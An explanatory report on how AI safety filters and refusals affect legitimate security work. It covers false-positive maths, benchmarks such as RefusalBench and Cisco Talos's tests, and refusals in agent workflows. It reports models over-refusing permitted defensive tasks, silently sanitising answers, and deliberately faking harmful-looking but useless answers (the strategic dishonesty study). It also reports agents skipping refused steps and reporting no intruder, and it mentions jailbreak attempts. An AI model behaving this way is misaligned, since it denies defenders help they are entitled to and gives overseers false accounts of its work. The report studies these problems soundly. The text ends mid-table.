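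Fable 5's filters did better in Anthropic's tests. Outside researchers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, although the UK institute had made progress towards one. In another test, Fable answered none of the harmful requests sent as single messages, even when testers used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But before the end of June, a reported way around the safeguards had contributed to the export controls.

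### How many flagged requests are malicious?

Even an accurate filter will flag mostly legitimate users if attackers are rare. Suppose a hypothetical service receives a million requests, 1,000 of them malicious. Its filter catches 95 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others.

| Requests | Total | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
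| Legitimate | 999,000 | 19,980 | 979,020 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 20,930 | 979,070 |

Only 950 of the 20,930 flagged requests, or about 4.5 per cent, are malicious. Legitimate requests are so much more common that the 2 per cent of them flagged far outnumber the 95 per cent of malicious requests flagged.

Real filters also make many mistakes, though the published figures are not directly comparable. On a deliberately difficult test set, the slower tier of OpenAI's filter caught 77.8 per cent of the prompts it should have flagged, but only 37.1 per cent of its flags were correct. For the model's answers, the figures were 88.8 and 24.1 per cent. Ordinary traffic contains many easy cases and far fewer attacks, so the share of correct flags there could be higher or lower.

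A correct flag doesn't necessarily mean the user is an attacker, either. OpenAI counted a flag as correct if the text was high-risk dual use, which includes a good deal of authorised security work.

Anthropic also runs a monitor in which Claude assesses each conversation after replying. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that the monitor picks out 94 per cent of the high-priority conversations found by a more expensive classifier, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. If 1 in 1,000 requests were malicious (an invented rate), about 9 per cent of its flags would be correct. That may be good enough, because the monitor marks conversations for review rather than blocking them.

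Anthropic charges for certain requests that its filters block before any answer, but only in categories where it has measured few false positives. As of September 2026, these categories included biology but not cybersecurity, which suggests that Anthropic had not measured similarly few false positives for its cybersecurity filters.

A provider might still reasonably accept the hypothetical filter. It interrupts about 21 legitimate requests for every malicious one it stops. If each interruption takes ten minutes, legitimate users lose three and a half hours in total. That is a small loss for preventing a serious break-in, unless the attacker succeeds on another attempt. Fallback routing can reduce the lost time, since many of those users will still get a useful answer.

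A broad filter can also let a developer release a model sooner. Anthropic defends Fable 5's initially broad biology filter by saying that the alternative was to delay the model until a more precise filter was ready. The same reasoning applies to security, where most users of a new model never ask for an exploit.

False alarms can fall very unevenly, however. If 1 request in 20 in the invented example concerned security, and all the malicious requests and false alarms were among them, the filter would wrongly flag about 41 per cent of legitimate security requests, even though its average for all legitimate users is 2 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms also add to its reviewers' work and can delay the discovery of someone malicious.

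## How can an answer be weakened without a refusal?

A model can reply politely and at length but leave out the detail a defender needs. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 50 security questions of uncertain purpose to eight models. Of the 400 replies, 76 were useful but held back technical help, nine were refusals and 14 were blocked by the provider. Some of those restrictions may have been justified. No published study seems to have measured how much technical detail legitimate security users lose this way.

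### A malware report with its evidence removed

Suppose someone sends the engineer's company an invoice with a malicious program hidden in it. A malware analyst runs the program on an isolated test machine, gives the recorded results to a model and asks for a report. Her colleagues will use the report to search the company's computers for the program and set up alerts.

| What the team needs | Usable report | Sanitised report |
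|---|---|---|
| File hashes | The hashes of the attachment and of a second file that it installs | "The attachment is malicious" |
| Persistence | A scheduled task called InvoiceSync starts the program at each login | "The program may survive a restart" |
| Network indicators | The program contacts updates.example every ten minutes, and its code also contains the address backup.example | "The program may communicate with outside servers" |
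| Confidence | High for the hashes, the task and the first address, which the test recorded; low for the second address, which the program never contacted | "The program is dangerous" |

A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file's contents. Searching for a hash finds exact copies of the file, but an attacker can change the hash by altering a single byte. The team also needs the scheduled task and the network address, which may stay the same in an altered version. The confidence ratings help the team decide what to do with each item. For example, the team might block the first address immediately but only watch for the second, which could belong to a harmless service.

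Every statement in the sanitised report is true, but the team could not write a search or alert from it. Leaving out where the program hides and which server it contacts also protects almost nobody, because the attacker already knows both. Leaving out the malicious code itself is easier to justify, because the team can usually detect the program without a working copy and somebody else could reuse one.

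Some changes to an answer don't weaken it. For example, analysts often put brackets around the dot in a malicious address so that nobody opens it by accident, and any reader can restore the original address.

### Five kinds of weakening

The sanitised report replaces specifics with general advice. A specialist would see the problem immediately, but a manager might not.

Missing steps are harder to notice when the rest of the answer is detailed. An answer might explain how to delete a malicious scheduled task but leave out a second file that recreates the task at the next login. Staff would follow the instructions, see the task disappear and believe the machine was clean.

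A model can also remove indicators or code from its answer. Readers can tell that something is missing if the model leaves a placeholder such as "address withheld", but not if it lists four of five addresses without comment.

Warnings can replace the content of an answer. *Refusal Steering* (2025), which classifies the ways models avoid sensitive questions, includes replies that mostly explain why the question is a problem, and replies so full of words like "theoretically" that nobody could use them. In its example, someone asks how hackers usually break into computers and gets a promise of "general educational terms" but no methods. Warnings do little harm when the answer still contains usable help. Yang and colleagues count such an answer as full compliance however many warnings it has, which seems right, because a report with every hash and three paragraphs of caution is tiresome but still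 usable.

Finally, an answer can get a crucial detail wrong. If one character of a malware file's hash is wrong, a search for that hash finds nothing, and the team may conclude that no computer is infected. Most such errors are probably ordinary mistakes, though models can also make them on purpose.

### Why training can favour a partial answer

In the safe-completion training that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, the reward is the response's safety score multiplied by its helpfulness score, both from 0 to 1, instead of a mark for correctly refusing or complying. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, the safety score falls with the severity of a policy violation. A response can earn a high helpfulness score by doing the task, or indirectly, by offering safe alternatives or a well-explained refusal. Some invented scores for the engineer's proof of concept show the effect:

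| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working proof of concept | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General guidance on unchecked lengths | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Training on these scores makes the model more likely to give the general guidance. Training would favour the working proof of concept only if that answer's safety score rose above 0.6, so the result depends on how dangerous the proof of concept is under the policy and in the grader's judgement. A bare refusal scores lower than the guidance either way, so this method can replace refusals with partial answers.

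A partial answer is often better than a refusal, particularly when it is open about its limits. When asked for the electrical details of the firework igniter, GPT-5 openly declined to give currents or resistances, and instead provided a list of questions for the manufacturer and a circuit template without numbers. But the published formula has no separate penalty for leaving something out without saying so.

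Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each. Their most controlled comparison was between two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and slightly more helpful when its answers were safe. On malicious prompts, its helpfulness was more than one point higher on a four-point scale. GPT-5 was safer than the older o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many other ways.

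The method also made the remaining failures less severe. In a separate test on biology, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

The helpfulness scores need more careful reading because they cover only the answers the grader considered safe. In the firework example, o3's full answer would count as unsafe and be excluded from its average, while GPT-5's partial answer would be included and could score three out of four. Average helpfulness could therefore rise from o3 to GPT-5 even though a licensed technician got less help.

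A comparison by human reviewers avoids this problem because the reviewers judged the helpfulness of all the answers. They found GPT-5 more helpful on 56 per cent of 2,000 prompts and o3 on 32 per cent. The reviewers had a good record on office and professional work, but Yuan and colleagues do not describe them as security specialists. A reviewer without that background could easily prefer a clear, well-organised malware report and not notice that an address was missing.

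### Partial answers in 2026 models

In Yang and colleagues' test, the three GPT-5.6 models restricted 47 of 150 replies and refused only once themselves, while filters blocked another 14 requests. This is what one would expect from safe-completion training, but other developers' models can behave similarly. GLM-5 restricted 12 of its 50 answers, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 together restricted only six of 100 and refused none.

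*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of GPT-5.4's behaviour to safe-completion training, but it tests no later OpenAI model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports stronger protections against harmful cyber actions for GPT-6 Astra, but these need not involve safe-completion training.

An earlier refusal in the conversation makes weak answers more common. When Yang and colleagues inserted two invented refusals of the same question, restricted answers rose from 76 to 128 and refusals from nine to 35. Of 400 clearly harmless questions, 397 still got full answers. However, the questions came from a public security forum, and none required a model to work through a long log or a captured program.

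Uppaal and colleagues studied 20 models on 115 tasks from seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and privacy. They wrote each task with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious purpose. On the ambiguous versions, the models hardly ever refused:

| Response to the ambiguous version | Share of responses | Share of these that the grader judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete help with a safer, related task | 54% | 19% |
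| High-level discussion of the original task | 22% | 58% |
| Direct answer to the original task | 22% | 52% |

If the automated grader is right, a high-level answer that leaves out the procedure can deprive a defender of useful detail and still help an attacker. But models may discuss the riskiest tasks only in general terms, which would raise the unsafe share of high-level answers. The grader was also imprecise. On ambiguous prompts, its harm ratings differed from human ratings by an average of 0.78 points on a 0-to-3 scale.

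Concrete help with a safer task was much less risky, but it may not be what the user needs. If a malware analyst asks which address a program contacts and gets a good guide to monitoring network traffic, she still doesn't have the address.

One result suggests the loss is usually small. When a model's answers to both the harmless and the ambiguous versions of a request were safe, usefulness fell by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But that scale measures general satisfaction with the task, so a few missing indicators might hardly affect it.

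Usefulness also varied with the wording. Across five phrasings of the same ambiguous request, the gap between a model's most and least useful safe answers averaged 0.15. It was 0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.08 for GPT-5.4. These differences are modest, since one step on the underlying four-point scale is 0.33, but a test that recorded only refusals would miss them.

### Deliberately flawed answers

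Models can also give deliberately wrong answers. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2025), a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, studied this behaviour in more than 80 models. In one example, QwQ-32B gave instructions for making two poisons that do not exist.

The researchers gave each model clearly harmful requests and told it to give up exactly one of three values. It could give up helpfulness by refusing, harmlessness by complying, or honesty by writing something that looked harmful but would not work. The instructions included arguments and a worked example for each choice. The model then reasoned about the options, stated its choice and wrote its answer.

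Qwen3-32B chose the fake answer in 19.4 per cent of cases with its reasoning mode on and 5.1 per cent with it off. With reasoning on, Qwen3-14B did so in 2.2 per cent of cases and Qwen3-4B never did. GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never faked an answer. The rate rose with newer and larger models in Google's Gemini family, but the researchers found no reliable link between faking and ability across all the models. Grok 3 was honest, while Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 were not. The researchers found no clear explanation for these differences.

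In a second test, the researchers told the models to write convincing fakes and scored the results with eight automated judges of harmful content. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fakes received an average harm score of 0.91 out of 1, and every judge rated at least some models' fakes as harmful. A benchmark that relies on such judges could therefore record harmful compliance when a model had given no real help.

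These results do not show that models sabotage legitimate security work, because the requests were unambiguously harmful. The instructions also offered faking as an option, so even 19.4 per cent is not an estimate of how often Qwen3-32B would fake an answer unprompted. A model that mistakes a defender for an attacker might give the defender a faked answer too, but the study did not test this.

### Sanitising, inability and uncertainty

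A missing detail does not show whether the model withheld it, could not find it, or had good reason to doubt it.

Answers often omit useful details that would be harmless to include. In *HelpBench* (2026), a test of privacy, safety and security advice, 14 per cent of answers from 18 models scored below 65 per cent. Some recommended putting files in an encrypted vault without mentioning that this does not securely delete the originals. No safety policy would justify omitting that warning, so poor knowledge or carelessness is a better explanation.

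The clearest test would be to give one model the same task with and without its restrictions, and have experts score both sets of answers against a known solution. For instance, analysts might already have established 20 facts about a piece of malware. If the restricted version reports eight of them and the unrestricted version reports 16, the restrictions probably account for the difference. The four facts that neither version reports are more likely to reflect limited ability or weak evidence. The experts should not know which version wrote which answer, and they should count false statements as well as missing ones. Each version would need several runs, because a single run might omit a fact by chance.

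Pairs of models that differ only in their restrictions are hard to find outside the companies that train them. Lifting a filter does not remove trained habits, and comparing an answer with one from a weaker fallback model mixes the effect of restrictions with differences in ability. A special security model may have extra knowledge as well as fewer restrictions. OpenAI's two matched models come closest, but Yuan and colleagues scored the models' answers for general helpfulness, without a technical answer key.

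Outsiders can run a weaker test by using a harmless task that requires the same skill. Panfilov and colleagues took school mathematics problems that QwQ-32B had solved in a harmless version and changed only the story, so that a problem about lining boxes for a sailing trip became one about smuggling. They also instructed the model to protect safety by giving false answers to harmful questions. It then got 85 of 170 problems wrong. Inability is a poor explanation for so many errors, since the model had already solved the harmless versions.

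The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the model's hidden states, and it separated the correct answers from the newly wrong ones with 95 per cent accuracy. That figure is somewhat inflated because they used the same problems to choose which layer to examine. The method worked poorly on small models, and outsiders can't use it on closed ones.

Honest uncertainty usually applies to particular items and comes with reasons. In the usable malware report, only the second address has a low rating, because the program never contacted it during the test. If the analyst adds a recording of the program contacting that address, an uncertain model should become definite, while one that is withholding addresses should stay vague.

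| Cause of the missing detail | Same task without restrictions | Harmless task needing the same skill | After decisive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitising | The detail appears | The model succeeds | The answer stays vague |
| Inability | The detail is still missing | The model fails | The answer may still be wrong |
| Honest uncertainty | The doubt remains | The model is unsure only if the evidence is equally weak | The answer becomes definite |

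These are tendencies, and an answer can have more than one fault. The comparisons could still help with cases such as Cloudflare's, where models described a bug but stopped before establishing whether anyone could exploit it.

Yang and colleagues' study comes closest to measuring weakened answers directly in security, but it sorts answers into categories without counting what they lack. It groups replies that ask for necessary context with replies that withhold a method, although a request for context may reflect honest uncertainty. An answer counts as full compliance if it provides the requested help. The researchers did not test whether that help works, so a malware report with a false hash could count as full compliance.

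### Open and silent weakening

Suppose a company has a model write 200 malware reports, and ten of them lack important indicators. If each of those ten includes a note of what is missing, an analyst can redo them. Otherwise, she has to either trust all 200 or check them all, which would take 50 hours at 15 minutes a report.

Weakening an answer without saying so does have an advantage against attackers, because an attacker who sees a refusal knows the attempt has failed and can keep adjusting the request until it works. Panfilov and colleagues ran an automated attack on a version of Qwen3-32B that they had told to fake its answers. The attack appeared to succeed, but their classifier identified 96 per cent of the apparently harmful answers as fakes. An attacker would have to try the instructions to find out that they were fake.

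The researchers nevertheless advise against encouraging such behaviour, partly because it could spread to other subjects. An even stronger objection in security work is that safeguards can flag far more defenders than attackers, so most of the false answers could go to defenders. A refusal delays their work, but a false hash may lead a team to stop looking for an intruder who is still there.

Saying what an answer leaves out helps an attacker much less than including it would. A note such as "This report leaves out the network addresses" would not help anyone run the malware, but the analyst would know to copy the addresses from her own test results.

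## How is over-refusal measured, and what do current models score?

Researchers usually measure over-refusal as the share of legitimate prompts that a model refuses. A low share means little on its own, because a model that helps everyone, including attackers, scores zero. In a biology test from May 2026, the model that refused most often ranked 13th of 19 at separating dangerous requests from harmless ones. For security work, developers have published results mainly for models with their filters switched off, but most customers use them with filters on.

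### The basic measure

The usual name for this share is the false refusal rate:

false refusal rate = legitimate prompts refused ÷ all legitimate prompts

If a model refuses 30 of 200 legitimate requests, its over-refusal rate is 15 per cent. The harmful-compliance rate is how often the model helps with prompts it should refuse.

Suppose two models each receive 100 legitimate and 100 harmful requests. Model A refuses five of the legitimate requests and ten of the harmful ones, while model B refuses 15 and 90. Model A has the lower false refusal rate, but it helps with 90 harmful requests and refuses the two kinds at similar rates. Youden's J accounts for both kinds by subtracting the refusal rate on legitimate requests from the refusal rate on harmful ones. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses both kinds equally often scores 0. Model A scores 0.05 and model B scores 0.75.

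The harmful prompts also need to resemble the legitimate ones. If every harmful prompt asked for ransomware and every legitimate one asked for help with a bug, a model could score well just by reacting to the word "ransomware". In a matched pair, only the dangerous part changes. For example, the engineer's request to demonstrate a flaw on her test copy could be paired with a request to demonstrate it on another company's live server.

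Early benchmarks mostly tested whether alarming words alone caused a refusal. XSTest, as Weidener and colleagues summarise it, used 250 handwritten safe prompts, in ten categories, that superficially resembled unsafe prompts. OR-Bench extended the idea to 80,000 prompts and 32 models, and found that models with stronger safety training tended to refuse harmless requests more often. Meta's CyberSecEval 2, from 2024, measured the false refusal rate in security, using harmless questions that could be mistaken for requests to help with an attack. These benchmarks' original scores are for models that developers have since replaced.

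### What the developers report

AI companies publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, with most major releases. They run most of these tests themselves, choose the prompts, and decide which requests are legitimate.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) covers benign, dual-use and malicious security tasks for agents, but its summary compares models without giving percentages. Anthropic makes a similar comparison for Claude Sonnet 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents its main over-refusal result as a chart.

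| Model | Legitimate requests | Malicious or harmful requests | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Helped more often than any other model compared | Refused less often than any other model compared | Security tasks for agents, filters off |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Refused more often than Sonnet 4.6 | Refused much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 | Security cases in Claude Code |
| GPT-6 Astra | Refused less often than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 | Handled more safely than by those models | Difficult prompts on several subjects, filters off |

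Opus 5.5 helps both defenders and attackers more readily than the other models do, while Sonnet 5 is stricter with both than its predecessor. Neither result shows that a model has become better at distinguishing defenders from attackers. The Opus 5.5 result is fairly credible because a company has little reason to falsely report that its new model refuses the fewest malicious requests.

But that result describes a model that security staff often can't reach. Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks sent to Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). CyberDualEval tested Opus 5.5 with its filters on. Its results for requests with no introduction give Opus 5.5 a false refusal rate of 47 per cent and a J of 0.53, if every request the model didn't help with counts as a refusal, including those rerouted.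 The two tests used different tasks, so the filters may not explain the whole difference.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives from its filters than Fable 5 had at launch, but defines a false positive as blocking a use that the filter was not intended to block. If Anthropic intends to block proofs of concept, blocking the engineer's harmless one does not count as a false positive. The filters on Fable 5.1 still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5.

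In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that model's card, the blogger thezvi says the model's filters trigger 85 per cent less often than Fable's. This is partly because they now permit source code analysis. A fall in the trigger rate can therefore come from a looser policy as well as a more accurate filter. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily chose a wider safety margin while it works on reducing false positives.

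Results for one model may also be a poor guide to its successor. Sonnet 5.5, released on 28 September, is the first Sonnet with cyber safeguards (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5*). A security team that relied on Sonnet 5's test results could therefore find that Sonnet 5.5 blocks more of its work.

OpenAI built its main tests for Astra from real conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates are not typical of ordinary use. The main score is the share of responses that OpenAI's policy allows. A model could raise that score by refusing more, so OpenAI also plots the score against helpfulness on legitimate requests. Astra does better than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on the two measures combined, and OpenAI says it also gives fewer excessive warnings. However, the comparison combines several subjects, so it doesn't show how Astra handles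 security requests.

Falcon Internet, a company blog, reports second-hand that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of disallowed cyber tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59 per cent. Even if these figures are accurate, the comparison would need matching figures for legitimate tasks to show whether Astra is better at separating attackers from defenders. OpenAI's policy also affects what counts as disallowed. The broadly released Astra reviews and patches code but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A test based on that policy would count refusing an engineer's legitimate request for such an exploit as a success.

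### Cisco Talos's counts

Independent counts of refusals in realistic defensive work are rare. Cisco Talos' *Choose your fighter*, published on 20 August 2026, tested 66 combinations of model and reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. All the models came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Each model received 80,054 synthetic records representing six hours of activity on a company's network. It had to use ordinary command-line tools to judge whether the records were real and give a score from 0 (real) to 100 (synthetic), so higher scores were better. Cisco Talos chose this task because it uses many of the same skills as an incident investigation but produces a single number that is easy to compare.

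In each round, four copies of the model worked on the records, each in a different role, such as threat hunter or network forensics analyst. Cisco Talos planned five rounds for each combination and counted a round only if all four copies produced valid reports. It allowed a limited number of retries.

Claude Fable refused so often in early testing that Cisco Talos left it out of the main comparison. Safeguards blocked 21 of its 31 attempts (68 per cent), even though the account had verified access. Cisco Talos obtained only ten of the 20 planned reports, and did not get all four at any effort level.

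Retrying hardly helped. There were 31 attempts at 20 reports, so 11 attempts were retries. If each blocked report was retried at least once, at most 11 reports were blocked on the first attempt. Ten of those were never completed, so retries succeeded for at most one report. This suggests that Fable's blocks depended much more on the role, the effort level or the way the model approached the task than on chance. All eight attempts at the highest effort level failed.

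Sonnet 5 had no refusals or blocks at low or medium effort, one at high, four at the next level and five at the maximum. If effort made no difference and these ten failures were independent, at least nine would fall in the top two levels only about once in 600 tests. Some may be repeated failures on the same report, and so not independent, but the pattern is still unlikely to be pure chance. A model that works for longer reads more of the records and writes more, so it has more opportunities to trigger a refusal.

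Cisco Talos counts refusals and blocks together because the analyst gets no report either way. If Sonnet 5.5 was the first Sonnet with cyber filters, most of the ten failures were probably refusals by Sonnet 5 itself. In that case, an organisation that raised the effort setting to get a better analysis could get none, and verified access wouldn't help because it only relaxes the filters.

Cisco sells security products and data-centre equipment, so it may benefit if customers run AI models on their own hardware. In an opinion piece six days later, which contains no measurements, Cisco Talos recommended that security teams control their own safeguards, for example by running a model themselves. The test results don't obviously serve Cisco's commercial interest, because hosted GPT-5.6 models took the top ten places. The test included no dangerous requests, so it can't show whether Fable's strictness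 stopped any attackers.

### How RefusalBench changed the ranking

RefusalBench, by Weidener and colleagues, gives the clearest example of a refusal rate producing a misleading ranking. Its 141 prompts about designing and studying proteins come in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set have the same task but different targets. In one set, the model has to design a protein that binds tightly to a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin on a US government control list.

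Fixed rules based on public databases and official lists sort the prompts into benign, borderline and dual-use groups. The groups have similar prompt lengths, and no technical keyword appears in only one group, so any consistent difference in refusals should come mainly from the target. The researchers sent each prompt five times to 19 models and had three judge models from other companies label the responses.

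The benchmark's 15 plainly dangerous prompts, kept separate from these sets, are positive controls. They show whether a model that rarely refuses legitimate work can refuse at all. Llama 3.3 70B refused none of the benign prompts, but it also refused in only one of its 75 runs on the controls. Eight of the 19 models reached the researchers' target of refusing at least 95 per cent of the controls.

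In the table, J is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones.

| Model | Refused overall (rank) | Refused, benign | Refused, dual-use | J (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% (1) | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 (13) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% (2) | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 (7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% (tied 3) | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 (4) |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% (6) | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 (6) |
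| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% (7) | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 (1) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% (10) | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 (8) |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate, but this is not a sign of safety because it refused benign and dual-use prompts almost equally often. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often and had the highest J. A model that refused every dual-use prompt and nothing else would have an overall refusal rate of 33 per cent.

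J gives equal weight to answering a dual-use prompt and refusing a benign one, which few people would accept for dangerous biology. Grok answered 18.3 per cent of the dual-use prompts, while Opus 4.6 answered none but refused 30.3 percentage points more of the benign prompts than Grok did. If there are equal numbers of dual-use and benign prompts, Opus 4.6 is the better choice when answering one dual-use prompt does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as refusing one benign prompt.

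The dual-use prompts describe plausible research, so it is also debatable whether a model should refuse all of them. If the positive controls replace them in the calculation, Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from eighth place to second. Grok stays first and Kimi falls to 15th, so the main finding holds, but the order between them depends heavily on which requests a model should refuse.

Weidener and colleagues call Opus 4.7 a regression because it refused far more benign prompts than Opus 4.6 and did no better on dual-use prompts. However, Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the test could not show an improvement. The test also included no disguised requests, which are a common reason for a wider safety margin. The finding is good evidence that the extra refusals hinder biologists, but weak evidence that they have no safety benefit.

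A model's measured refusal rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. On dual-use prompts, Gemini openly refused in 6.4 per cent of cases, deflected or changed the task in another 10.6 per cent, and gave only partial help in 64.3 per cent. Its refusal rate could therefore be 6.4 per cent counting only open refusals, 17.0 per cent if deflected or changed tasks are added, or 81.3 per cent if partial help is added too. Half of the 18 frontier models rarely refused dual-use prompts outright but often gave partial help.

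A developer's refusal rate can differ widely from an outside measurement. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's card, cites a refusal rate of 0.23 per cent on harmless requests about sensitive topics. In RefusalBench, Opus 4.5 refused 32.9 per cent of benign prompts, about 140 times the rate cited in the commentary. Both figures could be correct, because the prompts were different and RefusalBench tested the model through Anthropic's public service, which includes filters.

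### Which lessons apply to security

The matched design and positive controls can also be used in security evaluations, and CyberDualEval already applies a form of matching with its three-part tasks. The percentages don't apply to security, because providers have separate rules and filters for biology.

An average refusal rate can hide large differences between tasks. On harmless human proteins, the four Claude models refused 10.1 per cent of requests to predict a structure but 83.6 per cent of requests to design an enzyme. Refusal rates are likely to vary by task in security too, so a team that mostly reads logs may have a very different experience from one that tests exploits, even with the same model.

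Security has no equivalent of the official lists of dangerous biological targets, because the legitimacy of a request often depends on whether the target's owner has authorised the work. A security benchmark therefore has to specify the authorisation and the evidence for it, and experts have to judge whether that evidence is good enough.

### What a sound test needs

None of the tests in this table meets all six requirements.

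| Requirement | Student competition study | Cisco Talos | Weidener and colleagues | Summary of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels for legitimacy | No, assumed from the setting | No, assumed from the task | No, based on official lists | Not stated |
| Matched legitimate and dangerous prompts | No | No | Yes | Not stated |
| Repeated runs | No | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
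| Separate records for model and filter | No | No | Partly | Model only |
| Score for technical completeness | No | Partly, scores the conclusion | No, only a label for partial help | Not stated |
| Dates and versions | Model names | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Expert labels matter because a request's setting doesn't determine whether it is legitimate. A student in an approved competition can still ask for a tool that a provider has good reason to withhold. Several security specialists should label each request before seeing any model's answer, and the test results should include their disagreements.

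Running the same prompt several times can show whether a model's decisions are inconsistent, but it can't replace testing more prompts. RefusalBench sent 47 benign prompts five times each, producing 235 responses per model. It calculates margins of error as if these were 235 independent observations, which puts Opus 4.7's false refusal rate between 71 and 82 per cent. If Opus 4.7 nearly always makes the same decision on all five runs of a prompt, the effective sample size is closer to 47, and the range widens to about 63 to 86 per cent.

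In smaller tests, the uncertainty can be larger than the differences people want to measure. Five refusals in 50 legitimate prompts give a rate of 10 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 4 to 21 per cent. With 50 refusals in 500 prompts, the range narrows to between 8 and 13 per cent.

The records should show whether the model refused, a filter blocked the request or another model answered. Developers can run the same prompts with the filters on and off. Outsiders usually can't, but they can save the notices and codes that come with each response.

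Counting refusals also requires a reliable detector. The program that scored RefusalBench's positive controls matched the judge models on 97.3 per cent of a sample of 150 responses. The detector in the student competition study matched human reviewers on only 80 per cent of its sample. Even a perfect refusal detector would not catch the omission of a network address from a malware report, so experts also need to score answers against a list of required facts.

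A result applies only to the model and settings that produced it. Cisco Talos's results changed with the effort level. When Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts, the refusal rates of the three models from other companies varied by 27 to 87 percentage points, mostly because one prompt told them to refuse when in doubt. A report should therefore give the exact model version, the system prompt, the effort level, the account's access and the dates of the test.

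## What would make these models dependable for security work?

A model that refuses 5 per cent of legitimate requests may seem dependable to someone who asks one question at a time, but an agent that needs 20 answers to finish an investigation would complete only about a third of its investigations. Retrying gets past most random refusals, but it doesn't help when something in the task causes them. Preventing those refusals takes better rules or special access for vetted users, and teams also need a plan for working without the model.

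### Refusals in long tasks

Suppose someone breaks into the engineer's company and an agent takes 20 steps to investigate. At each step the model has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, whatever happened at the other steps. The chance that the agent gets through all 20 without a refusal is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

If the agent retries each refused step once, and the retry is also independent, a step fails only when the model refuses twice. The chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, so the chance of finishing all 20 steps rises to 0.9975²⁰, or about 95 per cent.

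| Chance of refusal at each step | 20 steps, no retry | 20 steps, one retry | 100 steps, no retry | 100 steps, one retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 99.8% | 37% | 99% |
| 5% | 36% | 95% | 0.6% | 78% |
| 10% | 12% | 82% | less than 0.01% | 37% |

These figures depend heavily on refusals being independent of each other. Suppose 19 of the 20 steps always succeed and a filter always blocks the other one because it involves reading a malicious script. The average refusal rate is still 5 per cent per step, but no investigation finishes and retries make no difference. An agent with a published refusal rate of 5 per cent could therefore finish nearly all of its investigations or none of them.

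Retrying a blocked request can achieve little. In one test, Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multi-stage simulated attacks, five times each. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the standard filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. If the filters let through one attempt in ten at random, they would block all 50 in only about one in 200 such tests. With the settings for customers Anthropic has approved for attack testing, the filters blocked nothing and the model completed 34 of the 50. The standard filters were meant to block an unverified user here, but a filter that mistakes a defender's log for an attack could block it just as consistently.

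An agent that automatically resends blocked requests could also cause the whole team to lose access, because OpenAI may withdraw a customer's access once suspicious activity passes a threshold. A reasonable limit is one retry, in a new conversation that contains only the material the step needs. If that is also blocked, the agent should pass the step to another approved model or to a person.

An agent may instead skip the refused step and carry on. Suppose it has to check the logs of 20 machines and the intruder left traces on two. If the model refuses to read those two logs because they contain attack commands, the agent reads the 18 clean ones and reports no sign of an intruder. Refusals tend to leave gaps where the hostile material is, whereas a network fault would be no more likely to affect those two logs than any others.

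When a model refuses a task, a substitute output can be harder to notice than a missing one. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* gives an example in which the model refuses to build a proof of concept but offers to build a "defensive verifier" and document the flaw. A person can decide whether that is good enough, but an agent that only checks whether the model produced a file could record the proof of concept as finished.

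### Judging a request by its content

Some of these refusals would disappear if the decision depended only on what a request would achieve. Linder and colleagues proposed a framework for this in February 2026. Security experts rated requests on five properties, ignoring any purpose the user stated. The table gives illustrative ratings for two defensive requests, using the researchers' categories.

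| Property | What it measures | Reconstruct a break-in from an attacker's log | Write a proof of concept for the invoice program |
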